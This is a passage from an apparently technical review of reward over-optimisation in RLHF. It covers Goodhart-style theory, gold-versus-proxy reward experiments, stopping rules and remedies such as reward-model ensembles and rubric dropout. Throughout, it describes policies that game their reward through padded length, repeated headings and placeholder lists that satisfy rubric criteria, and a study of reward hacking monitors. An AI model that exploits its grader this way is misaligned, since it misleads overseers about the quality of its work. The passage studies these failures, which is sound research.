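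$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid r] = \mathbb{E}[g] + \big(r - \mathbb{E}[g]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, a response that scores 4 points above average has an expected true reward 2 points above average. The reward model overrates such responses, but a higher score still predicts a better response.

Such noise can't make the true reward fall under the tilted policy. If the proxy reward is $r = g + z$, where $g$ is the true reward and $z$ is the noise, then $e^{\lambda r} = e^{\lambda g}e^{\lambda z}$. When $g$ and $z$ are independent under the reference policy, tilting acts on each separately, so the true reward rises as much as it would if the policy optimised $g$ directly with the same $\lambda$. Part of the KL comes from selecting for noise, so the true reward rises less for a given KL than it would under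 direct optimisation.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the policy into a region where the old correlation no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy that keeps lengthening its answers will pass the point where extra length helps. In terms of the covariance, with $e = r - g$ as the reward model's error,

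$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, g) = \mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, g)$$

Independent noise makes the last term zero. The sum turns negative only if the reward model overrates bad responses by enough to outweigh the spread in true reward. This happens with the exploit that scores 3 and is worth −1, because its error is 4 points while the weak and good responses have no error.

Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall, and their fitted curves have one term for the rise and another for the decline. The kind of noise in their formula can't produce a decline, so they attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not identify which responses the reward model scored wrongly.

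The argument about noise also has exceptions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy equal to the goal plus a discrepancy. Normally distributed discrepancies have only a weak effect, but if they follow a power law with thicker tails than the goal's distribution, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy values. The highest-scoring responses are then mostly those with very large errors.

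Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extend this to the KL penalty. They prove that if the error is independent of the true reward, both are light-tailed (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast), and the true reward is unbounded, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. With heavy-tailed error, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, yet do no better than it on the true reward. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very occasionally produces a response with an extremely high score. Heavy tails make these responses less rare than light tails would, so producing them slightly more often adds little KL divergence.

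Current reward models don't appear to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. They think independence is the less plausible assumption, since the errors of real reward models probably depend on response quality.

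Noise can also cause something like extremal failure when the preference data include few comparisons for some behaviour. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the standard preference model, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. If it does, fitting the reward model to convergence pushes the third response's score towards infinity, and a policy optimised for long enough ends up producing only that response. Further PPO steps can't correct the mistake, because they add no comparisons.

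### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward a given number of comparisons can buy. In their model each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. The developer has $M$ comparisons and allows the policy a KL of at most $K$. Whatever method the developer uses, the expected gain over the reference policy is at most

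$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The two parts of the minimum have separate proofs. The first holds because a policy with a KL of $K$ can't put enough probability on good responses to gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even if it is chosen with full knowledge of the true rewards. For the second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so a policy can't do better than picking the best of those $2pM$, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

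For example, with 100,000 comparisons, $p = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, the threshold $\log(1 + 2pM)$ is about 7.6 nats. At a KL of 2 nats, the gain is at most 2.0, and the policy may still benefit from moving further. The ceiling rises to 3.9 at 7.6 nats and is no higher at 50 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to 4.5. A policy below the threshold may therefore be under-trained, while a developer whose policy is far above it needs more preference data.

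The bound limits how much the true reward can rise but doesn't predict that it will fall. Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals the best estimate of the true reward given the data to show that developers can come within a constant factor of the bound. Optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, which levels off. Real reward models can be worse than the best estimate, in which case optimising them harder can lower the true reward.

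Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of those pairs. They took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimised against each small model with best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ sampled responses. For the smallest reward model, the peak gold gain fitted $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$.

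The logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the data support very slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. The plain logarithm fitted slightly better for the smallest reward model when the labels were noisy, with about a third differing from the noiseless ones. The square-root form fitted significantly better for the two larger models when the labels were noiseless. The gold rewards did not follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes, but the formula still fitted well.

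The gap is larger for PPO. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and tilting, the latter by reweighting the same 8,192 responses, and left policy training to future work. Neither method can produce a behaviour that is absent from the sample, whereas PPO can make a behaviour gradually more common until it dominates. KL values also aren't comparable in practice between PPO and best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL for the same improvement. Best-of-n reaches only about 8 nats even at $n = 8{,}192$, while KL under PPO without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A threshold of 7.6 nats therefore doesn't translate into a number of PPO steps, and a PPO run at 50 nats isn't necessarily past its peak.

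### When learning is slow

Theory can also explain under-training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that a policy can improve very slowly even when its reward model ranks responses correctly. This happens when the reward variance is low, meaning that nearly all the responses the policy is likely to write score about the same. The advantages are then tiny, and the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

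They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using another reward model as the true reward. One training reward ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were close together, with a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. Training on the perfectly accurate reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

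After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models, and the experiments used RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO. The ranking changed in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward model and sometimes fell. Low reward variance is therefore a reason to expect that a short run stopped before reaching the available gains in true reward, but high variance doesn't rule out a plateau or fall in a long run.

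The same effect can preserve an exploit. Suppose a reward model scores good responses at 2.00 and exploiting ones at 1.98. The ranking is right, so in principle optimisation will remove the exploit. But tilting changes the odds between the two by a factor of only $e^{0.02\lambda}$, so halving the exploit's odds takes a $\lambda$ of about 35. With $\beta = 0.05$, $\lambda$ stops at 20 however long PPO runs, so widening the gap between the scores would help more than adding steps.

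### When to stop

If the true reward may fall during training, a developer would want to stop just before it does. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a stopping rule geometrically. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. For a single prompt with three types of response, a policy is the share of responses of each type, and the possible policies form a triangle. Each reward function is then a direction, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far the policy lies along that direction.

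The directions of the proxy reward and the true reward differ by an angle $\theta$. In the interior of the triangle, an optimiser can move straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if $\theta$ is less than 90°. Eventually some share falls to zero and the optimiser reaches an edge. From there it can only move along the edge in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward, and this may lower the true reward.

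Each time the optimiser turns at a boundary, it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance it moves. Karwowski and colleagues prove that once this rate drops below $\sin\theta$ times its largest possible value, at least one true reward within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy would fall if training continued. At $\theta = 30°$, the developer should stop when the rate is half its maximum. A less trustworthy proxy has a larger $\theta$, so training should stop earlier.

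They tried this in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Stopping by the rule prevented every such fall, but lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The 19.3% depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

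The rule can stop training too early because it guards against a fall in any true reward that the angle allows, and most of them would have kept rising. With the exploit that scores 1, for example, the proxy and true rewards are about 49° apart. Moving in the proxy's direction replaces weak responses with good ones until 95% of responses are good and 5% are exploiting. Along the next edge, the optimiser would replace the exploit with good responses, but the gain per unit of distance is only 50% of the maximum, below the 76% that the rule requires. A developer who followed the rule would therefore stop with the exploit still at 5% and a true reward of 1.85, although continuing would have removed the exploit and raised the true reward to 2.

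The rule also requires an upper bound on $\theta$. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, but the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too low.

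## Experiments in which the true reward is known

In theory, the true reward may keep rising, level off or fall as optimisation continues, depending on the reward model's errors. Researchers need the true reward at many checkpoints to see which happens in a real run, but human judgements of every checkpoint are expensive. Most experiments therefore treat a stronger model's score as the true reward and train the policy on a weaker model's score. Researchers can then plot both scores along the whole run.

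### A large reward model in place of people

Later experiments follow a design that Gao and colleagues used in 2022. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. A GPT-3 policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and they labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, then ran PPO on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, mostly with no KL penalty.

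The labels contained no random errors, so any gap between the two scores came from something the proxy had failed to learn. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons each gave higher gold scores.

They also varied how long the reward model trained. Four epochs on 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one epoch on the same data, whereas one epoch on 8,000 comparisons gave a substantially higher score. If "too few epochs" means the reward model's epochs, this experiment gives no reason to add more without adding data.

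### Where the peak falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Under PPO, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The scale puts the initial policy at zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curve for a particular reward model. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty, for which earlier sections use the same letter.)

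Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$R'(d) = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum. Putting $d^*$ back into the formula gives a peak score of $\beta d^*$. The gold score returns to its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far from the initial policy as the peak, or 7.4 times the KL.

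With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.79 at $d = d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, a KL of about 20 nats. By 148 nats, it has fallen back to its starting value.

The peak's position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so small changes in the proxy can move it a long way. In the PPO runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. If a larger proxy lowered $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak would move from 20 nats to about 106, and its height would rise from 1.79 to 3.09. A run that stopped at 50 nats would then be past the peak with the smaller proxy but short of it with the larger one.

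Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on their data. They settled on the best-of-n counterpart, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they later tested it at $n = 60{,}000$. For PPO, they fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each curve and checked it against the rest. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training. This makes it less useful here, because a run that stopped much too early would end in that region.

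### From a peak to a step count

Since the KL in unpenalised runs grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps themselves. One KL reading from early in a run then gives a rough timetable. Suppose the KL reaches 1 nat at step 100, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ as before:

| PPO step | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.00 |
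| 200 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 450 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 800 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 1,220 | 148 | 0 |

Fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold scores, so an ordinary developer can't draw up this table in advance. Even with gold scores, the timing of the peak is sensitive to $\beta$, and a value 10% lower would put the peak 32% later.

The formula does say something general about the cost of stopping at the wrong time. Let $s$ be the number of steps divided by the number at the peak. Then $d = s\,d^*$, and the formula reduces to

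$$\frac{R}{R_{\text{peak}}} = s\,(1 - \log s)$$

for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A run half as long as the ideal one gets 85% of the available gain, and a run twice as long keeps 61% of it. On this curve, stopping at half the right length is the cheaper mistake.

Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters needed more steps than their usual, smaller policy to reach its peak gold score. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, but the larger policy had moved less after any given number of steps.

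Retraining the reward model on fresh preference data would delay the peak further. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers retrain it $k$ times during the run, and each new model has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. The peak then lies $k$ times as far out, so $k$ times as many steps would be useful. They derive this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Because the reward model changes during the run, the result does not support training longer against a fixed one.

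### What a KL penalty does to the curve

With a KL penalty, the KL levels off instead of continuing to grow with the number of steps, and a stronger penalty makes it level off lower. The gold score still depends only on the KL, so penalised runs cover less of the same curve. A policy that the penalty holds at 12 nats gets about the same gold score as an unpenalised run stopped at 12 nats, which is why Gao and colleagues liken the penalty to early stopping.

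If training continues, however, the stopped run can reach the peak, while the penalised run will stay near 12 nats no matter how many steps follow. The penalised run therefore isn't under-trained, even though a weaker penalty would raise its true reward.

They warned that this result may depend on the settings, based on some evidence they had seen, and they used mostly default settings for PPO throughout. Clipping, which slows the growth of the KL indirectly, also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

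They also explain why KL is a poor basis for comparing PPO with best-of-n. A policy can increase KL without affecting the gold or proxy score, for instance by swapping one synonym for another, and a small, well-targeted change can transform its behaviour with very little KL. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, although PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher peak gold score.

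### How widely the rise and fall appears

The experiment used one company's private models and noiseless labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated it with open models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences, and proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In most runs they also flipped 25% of the labels to approximate how often human labellers disagree. The gold score again rose and then fell under PPO.

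Whether optimising against a given reward model causes the true reward to fall seems to be partly luck. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models that differed only in their random seed, and optimised against each with best-of-n. The model with the highest loss on held-out comparisons showed no over-optimisation, while some with lower loss did.

The pattern also appears in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives train the policy directly on preference pairs, making preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4's preference for the policy's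 summaries over those in the dataset served as the true reward. Under loose constraints, most runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest hardly over-optimised at all when trained with a method called IPO.

This is weaker evidence about PPO than it may look. A direct preference method never samples a response during training, so nothing limits the probability of responses outside the data. Suppose labellers compare the same two responses twice and prefer a different one each time. The DPO loss is equally low whether the policy splits its probability between the two or gives all of it to a third response that nobody has compared. PPO would at least sample the third response and get a score for it.

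Rafailov and colleagues found that the PPO formula fitted their win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$. The choice of formula changes how much of the gain is lost by stopping at the wrong time. On the quadratic, a run half as long as the ideal gets 75% of the gain, and a run twice as long gets none. On both curves, running twice as long as the ideal loses more than running half as long, but the 61% figure holds only if the logarithmic formula is right.

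The timing of the peak varies even under one algorithm. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, ran PPO on four base models with dialogue data and measured each policy's win rate against the supervised model, with another language model as judge. With Gemma2-2B, the proxy reward kept rising after about 10,000 steps while the win rate declined. With Gemma2-9B, this divergence began at about 1,500 steps. With Qwen3-4B-Base, both measures improved gradually with no evident collapse. The learning rates also differed between models, so the base models may not explain the variation in timing. Still, a rule such as "train for 5,000 steps" would have stopped the Gemma2-2B run before its decline and the Gemma2-9B run long after its decline began.

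Not all of this is over-optimisation. In the Gemma2-9B run, the proxy reward itself collapsed after about 2,600 steps, and the win rate fell to zero. A run against Llama 3.1-8B's reward model ended similarly. Fu and colleagues attribute this to large rewards, which make the value model hard to train.

### Changes that soften the decline

Coste and colleagues scored each response with five reward models. They took as the reward either the lowest score or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. A poor response then earns a high reward only if all five models overrate it, or most of them do to a similar degree.

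Either version alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it over 3,000 PPO steps. With a single reward model, preventing it took a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy's final gold score was considerably lower. This fits the comparison with early stopping, since a strong penalty can avoid the fall in gold score by keeping the policy well short of the point where the score peaks.

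When Coste and colleagues extended the ensemble runs to 10,000 steps, the gold score stayed close to its best. They conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The experiment covered one size of proxy, and the five models in an ensemble learned from the same comparisons, so they probably share some errors. The PPO learning rate also decays towards a tenth of its starting value, so late steps may have changed the policy little.

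The length of these runs is also unclear, because a "PPO step" could be a round of sampling or a single gradient update. Each round collected 256 responses, which PPO split into batches of 32 and went over four times, giving 32 updates per round. Over 3,000 steps, the runs therefore sampled 768,000 responses if a step is a round, or 24,000 if it is an update.

Fu and colleagues changed the reward itself. Instead of the proxy reward $r$, their policy receives

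$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the reference policy and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. A response 1 point above the reference response earns 0.73. At 3 points above it earns 0.95, and at 6 points 0.998. The last 3 points are therefore worth only 0.045. With the KL coefficient of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, a raw gain of 3 points would justify 600 nats of drift, whereas the transformed gain justifies 9.

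After one epoch of ordinary PPO on a dataset of general instructions, Gemma2-2B beat the supervised model in only 0.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and its responses were more than twice as long on average. With the transformed reward, it won about 71% of comparisons after adjustment for length. But the transformed reward improved the best checkpoint of a run only a little. Its main benefit was that the win rate stayed near its best for longer, so the choice of stopping point mattered less.

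### A run against a rubric

Policies can also over-optimise proxies other than reward models. In rubric-based training, a language model judges each response against a written list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted fraction of criteria that the response satisfies. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked such runs unusually closely. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with rubrics of about 30 criteria each. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value model with the average score of a group of responses (here 16) to the same prompt.

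gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model, supplied the training reward. Every 20 steps, both this proxy judge and a gold judge, claude-sonnet-4-6, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 questions from HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The gold judge costs about 20 times as much per token, so it was too expensive to grade every training response. Neither the questions nor the grading criteria appeared in training, so the test also measured how well the learned behaviour transferred.

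The gold and proxy scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, about halfway through the first epoch, and then declined. The proxy score kept rising, reaching 72% by step 600, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to 44. Between steps 400 and 600 the policy earned 98% of the available reward on its training prompts, so the training score did not reflect the decline.

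A parallel run on science questions went the same way but fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Yang and colleagues repeated both with smaller models:

| Run | Best gold score (%) | Mean gold score, steps 400–600 (%) | Same steps, with rubric dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion parameters | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
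| Medical, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

The second column is the best of about 30 readings, so chance inflates it slightly and exaggerates the fall. That could explain some of the 3 to 5 point fall in the medical runs, but it can't plausibly explain the 16 to 22 point fall in the science runs.

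The gold judge has its own biases. A constant bias would only shift its whole curve up or down, but a bias that changes with the policy could make the curve bend downwards while the proxy's rises. For instance, if the gold judge disliked bullet points more than doctors do, a policy that gradually added them would seem to get worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and also looked at the responses. Late in training, these were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure but contain little else.

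The last column shows results with their remedy, which leaves out a random half of each rubric's criteria at every step. A template that satisfies one criterion then gets no reward for it about half the time. The peaks hardly changed, but the later decline was smaller in most runs. In the large science run, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. The gap between these two runs persisted when Yang and colleagues extended them to two epochs.

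The medical gains are less certain than they appear in the table, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues trained the medium-sized medical model with dropout twice. The first run averaged 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the second averaged 23.1%, no better than training without dropout.

### What the climb to the peak shows about stopping early

Any policy whose true reward is still rising is under-trained by definition, so under-training certainly happens. In the medical run, stopping at step 100 would have missed part of the gain. Coste and colleagues had to double the run to 6,000 steps with their largest proxies because the policy improved so slowly. A developer who reuses the step count from a run with a small reward model could easily stop too early with a large one.

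But the rise often lasted less than one epoch. The peak came about halfway through the first epoch in the medical run and slightly earlier in the science run. Under loose constraints, Rafailov and colleagues mostly saw it within the first quarter of the epoch. For these runs, one full epoch would already have been too much training. The main exception among runs with unmodified rewards is the Qwen3-4B-Base run of Fu and colleagues, which may have had more to gain from further training.

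The rising part is also evidence against the removal claim, at least on average. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, both scores start at zero, so any gap between them opened during training, and it was already there while the gold score was still improving. Yang and colleagues also describe a widening gap. Neither group reports a period in which further training on the same reward brought the two scores back together. But a gap can widen without an exploit spreading, because selection for independent noise is enough to widen it. A particular exploit can also fade while the policy learns others.

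Rafailov and colleagues come closest to supporting the removal claim. They measured how much response length explains a DPO policy's implicit reward, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the reference policy does. Length explained more of this reward for small models and for policies under tight KL constraints. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or little room to move relies on simple features first. If so, a policy that stays close to its starting point would favour length disproportionately, and would learn subtler features as it moved further.

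However, the measurement doesn't show that the policy stops exploiting length. Length can explain a smaller fraction of the reward because the policy has also learned other things, while its responses stay as long or get longer. Rafailov and colleagues also trained some models with a correction for length, and those over-optimised too, so length can't have been the only feature they exploited.

### What a gold score leaves out

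Gao and colleagues regard the use of a gold reward model in place of a person as the main limitation of their design, because labels can themselves differ from what people want. Labellers may, for example, choose a response that only appears to do what they asked. In a synthetic experiment, the gold model's score defines quality. If the gold model overrates long answers and the proxy learns to do the same, both scores rise together as the answers grow, and the plot shows under-training where a human reader would see an exploit. Quality as judged by human readers may therefore peak earlier than the gold score.

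To check their language-model judge against human judgement, two of Fu and colleagues labelled 200 pairs of responses. They agreed with the judge about 75% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78%). But all the pairs came from runs with the transformed reward, which largely avoided exploitation, so the check gives little evidence of how well the judge recognises a policy that has learned to exploit its reward model.

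Gold scores are also averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave differently. Gao and colleagues give the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as $n$ grew. With one sample the answer was a muddled passage about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. At $n = 10$ it was "A sponge" (0.48), at $n = 100$ a description of a tornado (−0.34), and at $n = 30{,}000$ a pothole (0.55). The proxy score rose with each change. Judging by this prompt alone, someone could conclude that the optimisation had gone too far at 100 samples and not far enough at 10,000.

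An average also doesn't measure the exploit share, which can grow while the true reward rises, as in the earlier examples. These experiments document exploits mostly with samples from late in training. Coste and colleagues print an answer about the nearest airport to Seattle in which a policy trained on a single reward model keeps repeating that the airport is "a major hub". They infer that the reward model favoured length regardless of content, but they don't count how many answers did this.

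Yang and colleagues come closer with their "overclaim" figure, the fraction of criteria that the proxy judge accepts and the gold judge rejects. At step 600 it was 42% in the large medical run and 43% in the science run. But the figure counts criteria rather than responses, and it mixes templates that look deliberate with honest answers that the proxy judge overrated. They also report that every late response in the large science run ran to the length limit, so if running on is the exploit, its share late in training was 100%. The observation covers only late training, so it can't show whether such responses were already common at step 200, when the gold score peaked.

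## Experiments that lengthen training or reuse each batch more often

Gold scores along a run show when that run passed its peak, but a checkpoint halfway through a long run isn't the same as the end of a run half as long. Many runs shrink the learning rate towards their planned last step, so the updates in a short run get smaller sooner. A more direct test of the "too few epochs" explanation is to change the length of training, or the number of passes over each batch, while keeping the algorithm and the reward the same. Much of this evidence comes from settings close to RLHF, such as mathematics problems with checkable answers, so applying it to RLHF takes some interpretation.

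### Doubling the length of a run

In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python code that redraws a scientific chart from a picture. The model compares its drawing with the original, lists corrections and revises the code. The researchers used a version of PPO that computes separate advantages for the corrections and the code.

The reward comes from a program rather than human preferences. The program breaks both charts down into text, shapes and layout, then averages four scores for how well the text, layout, style and colours match.

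Duan and colleagues extended the standard run from 1,000 steps to 2,000. During the run they measured the reward on RealChart2Code, a benchmark of charts drawn from real datasets, and had GPT-4o judge the drawings independently. The two measures moved together throughout. After step 1,500 the judge's score fell from 3.6 to 3.5, while the best commercial model scores 9.0 on the same benchmark. Duan and colleagues conclude that the policy had not learned to exploit the reward, and they recommend stopping between 1,000 and 1,500 steps to save computation.

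A change of 0.1 is too small to count as over-optimisation. There is a slight hint of under-training at 1,000 steps, because the larger of the two trained models scored 3.4 in the main results. If the extended run used that model and the same scoring, the extra steps gained up to 0.2.

The flat stretch at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learning rate followed a cosine decay. If the decay covered all 2,000 steps and ended at zero, as such schedules usually do, the learning rate had fallen to about 16% of its peak by step 1,500. The last 500 steps would then account for only about 3% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, so they could hardly have improved or worsened the policy much.

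The independent judge, GPT-4o, is also less reliable on complicated charts. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human judgements on charts with few or no subplots, but only 0.32 on charts with four or more, where the reward's correlation was 0.46. If the policy had learned to exploit the reward on complicated charts, GPT-4o might well have missed it.

Duan and colleagues also replaced the reward with scores from a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and kept the rest of the framework. The reward rose almost to its maximum early in training, while the real quality of the charts stayed flat and low. On a second benchmark, ChartMimic, this policy scored 72.3, compared with 81.5 under the original reward. The paper gives the score before reinforcement learning as 77.1 in one table and 72.8 in another, so training on the small model's scores did not improve the policy and may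 have made it worse. Because the reward was already near its maximum, the policy would have learned almost nothing from more steps.

Ordinary PPO failed differently, even with the original reward and an equal compute budget. On RealChart2Code, only 57% of its programs ran without error, compared with 98.8% for the modified algorithm. Supervised training alone had reached about 90% or more, so PPO made the policy worse at writing working code. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling which of several corrections and revisions had earned the final reward. A poor result after a short run can therefore come from the optimiser, in which case more steps or a better reward may not fix it.

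In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found less reward hacking on easier problems than on harder ones. Doubling GRPO training on the easier problems from 400 to 800 steps left the rate almost unchanged, so slow learning did not explain the difference.

### Longer training on a learned reward

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training length in ordinary RLHF. That would take PPO runs of different lengths against one fixed reward model, counting exploits at the end of each. Coste and colleagues came fairly close with their extended runs, but they used ensembles of reward models and tracked the gold score without counting exploits.

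In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with PPO against their own reward models, and found that ordinary PPO was often unstable. Their version, PPO-max, combines several implementation choices, and they identify limits on how far the policy can move as the key factor. They report that PPO-max allows more training steps on more data. However, stability doesn't prevent the true reward from falling, because a stable run can keep optimising a flawed reward for longer than a run that breaks down.

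Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about an exploit in their paper *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-3-8B on a learned reward with PPO's clipped objective but no value model. The policy wrote two responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage was its reward minus the other's. During training, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off, and the responses grew longer along with it.

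They then trained the same model with a different objective, which replaces clipping with a penalty on large changes. This time the reward rose more slowly and the response length stayed stable. The final policies compare as follows:

| Measure | Before PPO | Clipped objective | Penalty instead of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length (%) | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
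| IFEval, following exact instructions (%) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |

With the clipped objective, the win rate rose by nearly 15 points, but by only 2 after adjusting for length, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers. The IFEval score fell by more than 12 points, so whether the true reward rose at all depends on whether it is measured by IFEval or by the adjusted win rate.

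This run counts against the removal claim, at least for length. The policy's answers got longer as it earned more reward, which is what we would expect from an exploit that adds to the score. But the benchmark scores cover only the start and end of training, so they don't show whether the true reward was rising or falling when training stopped.

Çağatan and colleagues credit the gentler updates for the stable length under the other objective. This policy may instead have moved less far from its starting point, and would have started to lengthen its answers later. The nearly equal unadjusted win rates are evidence against that, since the policy had reached a similar result with less padding. But its reward was still rising roughly linearly, so it may well have had more to learn, and only a longer run could show whether length would stay stable.

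### Going over the same batch again

A developer can also add training by raising the number of inner epochs. Each extra pass over a batch makes the responses more stale, meaning that the policy that generated them is more out of date.

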